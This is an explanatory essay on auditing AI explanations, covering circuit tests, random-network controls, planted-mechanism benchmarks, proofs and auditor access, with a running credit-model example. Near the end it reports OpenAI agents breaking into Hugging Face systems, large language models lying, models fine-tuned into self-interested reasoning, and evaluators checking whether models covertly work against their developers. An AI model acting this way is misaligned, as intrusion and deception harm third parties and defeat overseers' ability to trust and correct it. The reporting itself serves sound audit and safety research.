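A circuit passes each test when the data don't show a fault, so a faulty circuit can easily pass when there is little data. Suppose the full model beats a circuit on eight of ten inputs. The circuit would still pass an equivalence test at the usual 5% level, because a circuit with a true winning rate of 40%, the edge of the tolerance, would do at least that badly 17% of the time. With 100 inputs and the same proportion of wins, the circuit would clearly fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real faults.

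*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this work as the closest existing version of the testing it recommends for all kinds of explanation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* addresses the separate problem that a search through many candidates will find some that look good by chance. It repeats the entire search after randomly swapping labels within pairs, then checks whether the real result is unusual by comparison. The paper states that passing this test doesn't establish uniqueness.

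### Controls

The auditor should also apply the method where it ought to fail, such as to a network with the same design but random weights, because an explanation that would fit anything is uninformative. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored the description by how well a language model could use it to recognise words that activated the feature.

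In the largest model, descriptions of features from the trained and randomised versions scored about the same. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time the word occurred. A random network still preserves much of the structure of its input, which is probably why its features looked meaningful. The networks did differ in the range of words each feature responded to. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while features in the randomised versions still responded to only one or a few.

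This control costs little. If the analyst scores B random networks and k of them do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

(k + 1) / (B + 1).

Twenty random networks are therefore enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising only one part of the network, shuffling the labels, or using a half-trained copy. These controls need no new training if the developer kept earlier versions of the model, and they can show whether the finding depends on a particular part of the network or stage of training.

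Random circuits of equal size are a control for the search. Shi and colleagues found that the names and later-year circuits, which had both failed all three strict tests, matched GPT-2 better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. A circuit can therefore do far better than chance and still be a poor explanation. It can also be one of many. Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits, and all six of their tests involving random baselines gave statistically significant results.

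Swapping in values from other inputs helps show what information a component carries. If component A records missed payments, copying its value from another applicant with the same payment history should change nothing, while a value from an applicant with a different history should have the predicted effect. Both tests are necessary, because a swap that damages the network in some unrelated way can also change decisions. Shi and colleagues saw a warning sign of this when they used values from altered prompts on the names and later-year tasks. Replacing the whole model did less damage than replacing the circuit alone. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

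### Models with a planted mechanism

An auditor can't normally check an explanation method against the right answer, because nobody knows the true mechanism of a trained network. Researchers therefore build networks whose mechanism they know. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting transformer implements the program exactly, but it is unrealistic because most of its weights are zero and it uses little of the available space.

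In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to run known programs. During training, they swapped matching values in the program and the network and penalised any difference between their outputs. They also swapped values in components with no role in the program and penalised any change in the network's output. Without this second penalty, a network could pass every test of the planned components while other components did part of the computation. The collection has 86 models, most of which run Tracr programs. Training a model usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

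If a search program returns the wrong circuit on many of these models, an auditor has good reason to distrust it on other models. Earlier comparisons had not clearly ranked the search methods, but on this benchmark ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, did significantly better than a method that learns which components to keep.

A good result on the benchmark is less informative, because the second penalty removes the backups and parallel routes that produce rivals in ordinary language models. A method could recover every planted circuit and still miss component B in the credit system. Even so, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* finds cases in these models where a false circuit outscores the planted one. In one model, an edited version of the planted circuit wrongly scored higher than the original in 1.1% of comparisons when the replacement values came from other inputs, and in 71.7%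 when they were zeros. The edited circuits that wrongly scored higher with zeros agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often, on average. A likely reason is that the unplanned components may still contribute a constant amount, which zeroing them removes.

Planted mechanisms can also test what an analyst writes about a circuit. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled the role of each of 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits. AI agents built on models from early 2026 then examined the components and ran experiments on them. The best agent at classifying components chose the correct role from five general options 79% of the time, and the best at describing the overall task was right 83% of the time. The agents were much worse at describing what individual components did, with the highest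 average score being 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually started with a sensible hypothesis but went wrong while testing it, because their plans were incomplete or their code was faulty. Newer agents may well do better, but an auditor who uses one should read its experiments as well as its conclusion.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Rivals are harmless if they are the same explanation in different words. Sun and Toneva's method, which compares a model's internal states with those of its own variants and of another model, can help to check this. Each round makes two comparisons, one starting from each model. If s counts how often a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model, and n is the number of rounds, their measure is

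congruity = 1 − | s/n − 1 |.

Fifty rounds give 100 comparisons. If the models run the same algorithm, a model's own variant should be closer about half the time, so s/n and the congruity are both about 1. If its own variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. If its own variant is closer in 60 of the 100 comparisons, s/n is 1.2 and the congruity is 0.8.

On the names task, average congruity was high among GPT-2 models (0.73) and among Pythia models (0.92), but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models.

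A bank could use the method to check whether last quarter's explanation still applies to a retrained model. The method is less suited to comparing two rival explanations of one model, because the auditor would have to build a separate model for each rival algorithm and see which one the bank's model resembles. Sun and Toneva didn't try this. The method also creates variants by altering components that seem unimportant when removed one at a time, which is dangerous because both A and B in the credit system fit that description.

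### What a proof can establish

A search that finds no rival explanation is weaker evidence than a proof that none exists. The search may miss a rival, the list of candidates may omit it, or the tests may use too few cases to reveal a difference. More searching reduces some of these risks, but to exclude every rival, the auditor must check all the candidates or prove a result that covers them all.

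In simple cases, an auditor can prove that only one explanation fits. If the auditor knows that a score has the form a × income + b × years employed + c, three queries are enough. Suppose an applicant with zeros for both inputs scores 0, one with an income of 10 and no employment scores 5, and one with no income and one year of employment scores 1. Only a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0 fit these scores. The proof depends on knowing the form, since countless curved formulas pass through the same three points.

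Computer proofs can also cover ranges of inputs that no sample could exhaust. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* places a copy of the circuit next to the full network and gives both the same input. A verifier, which is software for proving facts about networks, then tries to prove that their outputs stay within a set distance of each other throughout the range. In tests on four small image-recognition networks, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the limit over the whole range. All of the circuits found with proofs did, and they were only slightly larger. Sampling took less than a third of a second per circuit on average, and proofs took from 3 minutes to about 50. Proofs over ranges of values for the parts of the network outside the circuit took up to 90 minutes. Verifiers can't yet handle the largest models, so they can't provide these guarantees for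 a large language model that screens applicants.

Even a proven circuit can have rivals. In the paper's example, a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, combines six components with XOR. One component copies x₂, two copy x₁, two compute "x₁ XOR x₂", and the last is always 0. The duplicates cancel out, so the network outputs x₂. The first component alone gives this output, and so does either copy of x₁ combined with either "x₁ XOR x₂" component. Five circuits therefore reproduce the network perfectly and need every component they contain, although only one of them has a single component.

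Proofs about inputs have the same limit. Researchers use verifiers to prove that some of an applicant's features guarantee the decision, whatever the others are. If a bank refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has no job, and both are true of an applicant, each fact alone guarantees the refusal, so the auditor has two proven explanations.

Proofs can still establish what all valid circuits have in common. Suppose that adding components to a valid circuit always leaves it valid, which the paper's strictest standard guarantees under certain conditions. Then if removing both A and B breaks the credit system, every valid circuit must contain at least one of them. A valid circuit with neither would stay valid after we added every other component except A and B, but that combination fails. The auditor can report that refusals for missed payments go through at least one of A and B, without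 having to decide between them.

### A protocol for a credit model

Suppose a bank's credit model is a small network with 20 components, and its file contains this explanation: "The model refuses applicants who have missed a payment, and component A is responsible." Either A or B alone is enough to produce these refusals, and the other 18 components play no part in them, but the auditor doesn't know this.

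Before running any tests, the auditor writes down which explanations count as candidates, how to score them, and how close two scores must be to count as a tie. Here the candidates are every circuit that can be made from the 20 components. A circuit's score is the share of 1,000 test applicants for whom it disagrees with the model, and only a score of zero passes.

| Step | Access needed | Result |
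|---|---|---|
| Run the bank's search 29 times with new seeds | the search software, and a copy of the model it can run on | "A alone" every time |
| Change the order in which the search tests components | the same, plus control of the settings | "B alone" whenever the search tests A before B |
| Search without A, then without A and B | the same, plus control of the candidates | B works without A, but nothing works without both |
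| Force A to 1, then B to 1, for an applicant with a clean record | permission to overwrite internal values | a refusal both times |
| Copy the values of A and B from other applicants | the same, plus other applicants' records | no change if the payment history matches, the predicted change if it differs |
| Run the search on 20 copies with random weights | the network's design, and permission to change the weights of a copy | no circuit this small passes in any copy |

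The 29 runs agreed only because the bank's program always tested B first and removed it, so an auditor who stopped there would have been falsely reassured. Changing the order revealed the rival explanation, and forcing each component to 1 showed that A and B can each cause a refusal alone. The 20 components allow 1,048,576 possible circuits, few enough to test them all. The search found no explanation without A or B, and a full test would establish whether one exists, at least for the 1,000 applicants tested.

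The auditor can now correct the file to read "The model refuses applicants who have missed a payment, and either A or B is enough." The file should also state which applicants, settings and interventions the tests covered. An auditor who is only allowed to submit applications can test the first half of the bank's statement by adding a missed payment to a clean record and seeing whether the decision changes. The decisions can't confirm the second half, about component A, so that auditor should ask the bank to delete it or provide more access.

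## Decisions when several explanations survive

An auditor may run every practical test and still have several explanations left. The bank can't always wait until only one remains, because it owes the applicant an answer and must decide whether to keep using the model.

### Acting on a range of answers

The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification for cases like this. The analyst reports every answer that the evidence allows, rather than adding assumptions until one remains. Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants, and 90% of those repay. Nobody knows whether the other 40% would have repaid. The repayment rate for all applicants could therefore be anywhere from 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, if none of them would have, to 54% + 40% = 94%, if all of them would have. More years of the same records would barely narrow this range.

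Mukundan and colleagues take a rule for regulators from Manski's work: an institution may act on a range only if the action is justified throughout it. Suppose the surviving explanations put some quantity between a lowest value l and a highest value u, and the permitted limit is t. The auditor should then

clear the model if u ≤ t, find a breach if l > t, and otherwise do neither.

For example, a bank's policy is that no proxy for ethnicity (an input that carries information about it) may cause more than 10% of an applicant's shortfall. The bank uses a vendor's score that adds separate points for each input. An applicant scores 10, and the pass mark is 20. Compared with a typical applicant who just passes, this applicant lost 6 points for low income and the other 4 for savings and postcode together. The postcode is a proxy because most people who live there belong to one ethnic group. In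 the files the auditor received, everyone from that postcode has low savings and nobody else does, so the auditor can't tell from the files how the 4 points divide between the two. According to the vendor's documentation, low savings never lower a score by more than 3.5 points.

The postcode therefore lowered the applicant's score by between 0.5 and 4 points, or 5% to 40% of the shortfall. The auditor can't clear the model or find a breach, because the share could be as high as 40% or as low as 5%. Reporting the midpoint of 22.5% as a best estimate would be a mistake, since the files contain no evidence that it is more likely than 5%. But the auditor can report that the model's score for the same application with an ordinary postcode would decide the matter. If that score is more than one point higher, the bank has broken its policy.

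The same range can justify one action and not another. Without the postcode penalty, this applicant would score at most 14, so the model would refuse the loan under every surviving explanation. Another applicant from the same postcode, also with low savings, scores 18. Without the penalty, they would score between 18.5 and 22, so the model would still refuse the loan under some explanations but not others. The bank should reassess the second application before sending a letter.

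Sometimes no option is right under every explanation. Manski has studied a rule for such cases, minimax regret, which selects the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose that using the model for another month does no harm if the postcode's share is 5% and 20 units of harm if it is 40%, while suspending the model does 6 units of harm either way. Keeping the model could do 14 units more harm than suspending it, while suspending it could do at most 6 units more than keeping it, so the rule selects suspension. These figures need to be justified, and so does the list of explanations, because a single far-fetched candidate can widen the range enough to block almost any action.

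### Does an explanation need to be unique?

One view is that it doesn't matter which explanation is true if all of them predict what the system will do and let people control it. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs work. Mukundan and colleagues accept a similar argument for AI: a randomised trial can show that using a system improves an outcome even if nobody can fully explain the system. The result applies only to what the trial tested. If doctors corrected the system's errors during the trial, the result doesn't show that the system can safely diagnose patients alone.

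Rival explanations that predict the same decisions are harmless to an engineer only if they also predict the same effect from the change the engineer plans to make. In the credit system described earlier, "A alone" predicted every refusal, but removing A would not have changed any of the bank's decisions.

Others insist on the true cause because blame and redress depend on it. If the postcode penalty broke the bank's policy, the bank should find everyone the penalty pushed below the pass mark and reconsider their applications. It owes them no such review if they lost the points because of low savings. Of the two earlier formulas that fitted every score on file, only the one that used age would support a complaint about age. Prediction and control are therefore not enough for redress. But redress rarely requires a unique explanation of the whole system. The auditor has to establish whether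 age or postcode counted, and by how much, but need not settle the dispute about the circuit.

A third view comes from research on accountability, particularly that of Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. As Kun (2025) summarises it in *Can AI be Accountable?*, an agent is accountable to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, if the forum can demand information, discuss it with the agent, and impose sanctions. Kun's historical example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let 25 elected barons demand redress from the king of England and enforce it. The barons didn't need to know the king's real motives to do this.

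Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, apply Bovens's account to the reasons AI systems give. They acknowledge the dispute over whether such reasons are faithful, but argue that a forum judges the explanation it receives because it can't observe the internal process. Courts can't read an official's mind either, but they can hold an institution to its stated reason, which can expose a bad reason. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 weighed the same debt ratio differently in two of the earlier loan applications. A bank held to the first reason would have had to explain the second decision, but only if somebody had compared the two files.

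A model is harder to hold to its reasons than an institution is. Nguyen and colleagues trained three open models on examples that justified breaking social norms, then gave them dilemmas such as whether to reveal a secret. The models' reasons shifted towards self-interest, but changing their instructions could suppress the shift or bring it out. A model's stated reason may therefore reveal more about its training and instructions than about any commitment it will keep. Kun adds that accountability requires sanctions, which in practice have to fall on the people or companies responsible for the AI. For both reasons, it makes more sense to hold the bank to the stated reason than to hold its model to it.

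This kind of accountability is a useful check when the cause of a decision is unknown, but it can't replace a search for the cause when the law forbids certain causes. A bank could give low savings as its reason, apply that reason consistently, and still be using a model that penalises applicants for their postcode.

### Querying the model on the point at issue

Often the auditor can skip the explanation and test the disputed claim directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining exactly what one wants to know, then running the model as many times as needed to find out. They note that a feature attribution of zero doesn't generally mean that the model ignores the feature. The auditor can check whether it does by varying that feature alone and seeing if the output changes.

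This works even if the auditor sees only approvals and refusals. Suppose each extra €1,000 of income adds 0.5 points to the vendor's score. The auditor finds the lowest income at which the model approves the application, once with the real postcode and once with an ordinary one. A €2,000 difference between the two incomes corresponds to one point, so a larger difference reveals a breach. If the auditor halves the remaining range with each query, six queries are enough to locate each income to within €500 in a range of €32,000.

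As with counterfactuals, the number of queries an auditor needs grows quickly when features matter only in combination. An auditor who doesn't suspect the postcode also won't think to test it.

### Fixing the procedure, or choosing a readable model

The bank can also choose its explanation method, comparison group and ranking rule beforehand and publish them. This takes little effort and makes cherry-picking harder. It also lets people check a policy such as "at most 10% of the shortfall", which means little until the bank says which applicants it will use for comparison. But publishing a procedure doesn't make its results true. If the bank had promised to split the 4 points equally between savings and postcode, every analyst would report 20%, and the correct figure could still be 5% or 40%. A fixed procedure can also preserve a poor choice for years, so it needs a review date.

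Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used. Rudin contends that readable models often lose little or no accuracy on data like this, where each input has a clear meaning. The data in a credit application is similar. It is less clear that the argument extends to systems that read medical scans or free text.

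If a readable model got 80% of decisions right and an opaque one 80.5%, a bank with 100,000 applications a year would make 500 more mistakes by choosing the readable one. But anyone could then see how many points each applicant lost on postcode, and the dispute over 5% and 40% would never arise. For a lender that has to give accurate reasons for each refusal, that could well be worth the extra mistakes, but the bank should measure the loss of accuracy on its own data before it decides.

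A readable model can still support several accounts of the world. Mukundan and colleagues illustrate this with a university that predicts students' performance from their test scores X₁ and leaves out the quality of their schools, X₂. If β₁ and β₂ are the weights the two inputs would have in a fuller model, the weight b₁ that test scores get on their own satisfies

b₁ − β₁ = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁).

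Suppose β₁ is 0.5, β₂ is 1, the covariance is 2 and the variance of test scores is 4. Then b₁ is 0.5 + 1 × 2/4 = 1. Anyone can read the weight of 1 in the university's formula, but half of that weight reflects the schools. If the university treats a low score as proof that a student has little capacity to learn, it penalises students for having attended poor schools. There is more than one possible explanation of why low scorers do worse, even though there is only one of how the formula reached its prediction.

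### A case for each claim

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions write a Validity Case, which sets out the evidence for each claim that supports a decision. The institution has to explain what each claim means, why the data measure it, which assumptions exclude rival explanations, and why the evidence applies to the people concerned. It also has to name who will answer a challenge and say what would make it stop relying on the claim.

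In the earlier hiring example, the employer wants to automatically reject applicants who the model predicts will leave within a year. The proposal contains three claims: that the forecast is accurate for new applicants, that it measures diligence, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. Accuracy among past employees doesn't fully support any of them. Those employees all passed the old selection process, so they may differ from new applicants.

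An assessor can reach four findings, each with its own consequence. The examples in the last column apply them to the bank.

| Finding | What the institution must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | reword or withdraw it | "This applicant is irresponsible" |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is too weak | find more evidence, narrow the use, or wait | "The postcode caused at most 10% of the shortfall", before the test |
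| The evidence supports a limited use | allow only that use, and monitor it | "People with this score default more often", for applicants like past borrowers |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions | the 10% claim, if a new postcode raises the score by 3 points |

This is the most useful response when explanations conflict, because the bank can keep the claims that don't depend on the dispute. It takes expert time, and the assessors need independence, knowledge of the field and access to the evidence. Without these, a Validity Case could easily become another form to fill in. Mukundan and colleagues say the proposal still needs testing, including whether different assessors would reach consistent findings.

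### Who has to prove what

A range of 5% to 40% extends both below and above the 10% limit, so the bank cannot show that it kept to the limit, and the applicant cannot show that the bank broke it. The decision therefore goes against whichever of them has the burden of proof.

Mukundan and colleagues place the burden of proof on the institution that relies on the claim. An applicant usually can't query the bank's model and may have no way to disprove a statement about hidden traits. The bank chose the model, benefits from it and can most easily get the missing evidence. If applicants bore the burden, a bank would also have a reason not to run the test.

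EU discrimination law already contains a version of this idea. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice considered a pay system so opaque that employees couldn't tell how their wages were set. It held that if a woman showed that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. Opacity alone did not shift the burden of proof to the employer.

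One objection is that a bank can never prove that its model contains no improper mechanism. Requiring such proof would ban most complex models and return the decisions to staff, whose reasons are also hard to verify. Mukundan and colleagues reply in part that human procedures need the same scrutiny. The burden is also easier to meet if it applies to particular claims. The bank would have to support "the postcode lowered the score by at most one point", which it can do with a few queries, and could drop any claim about circuits.

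A regulator should need stronger evidence to fine a bank than to refuse to approve its model. It can reasonably refuse approval while the model's upper figure exceeds the limit, but it should have evidence that the lower figure also exceeds the limit before fining the bank for a breach. If the limit falls between the two figures, the regulator can order the test.

### The access auditors need and get

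Someone outside the institution should be able to check the evidence, whoever bears the burden. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what kind of access helps with three tasks. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

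More queries and larger auditors helped more than access to the model's internals when the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. One benefit of more queries is lower sampling error. If an auditor tests 50 people from each group and about half of each group get approved, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 1 percentage point takes 5,000 people from each group.

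Internal access was decisive for detecting a developer who reported the model's response to a different input. This matters for direct querying because a dishonest bank could send the auditor answers that its deployed model never gave. In a third task, detecting lies by four large language models, access to one hidden layer was crucial, but access to further layers was not. More access didn't always help auditors detect kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can't see a model's internals may sometimes accept more data or computing power instead. That could be a good substitute when auditing a claim about a postcode, but testing a claim that component A causes refusals still requires permission to change A.

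Outside investigators have often had much less than this. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could address seven questions agreed in advance but couldn't query the main model involved.

OpenAI has since widened access somewhat. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), it announced agreements with four organisations, including Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the *Lion King* experiment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement. Two of the assessors also published accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with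 OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training | mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
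| Transluce | judge how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception | six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The founder of one AI safety group told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the scopes are very narrow, that only two assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

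Goodfire's task comes closest to testing mechanistic explanations, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve their models, and several workable explanations may be enough for that. A regulator who wanted to rely on one of those explanations would need to know which alternative explanations Goodfire had looked for and how.

Giving an evaluator access also doesn't give the public the evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could publish its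 main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions, but outsiders can't check whether they would interpret the evidence the same way. An evaluator in this position could at least state whether its conclusion holds under every interpretation it considered plausible and, if not, which ones would change it.
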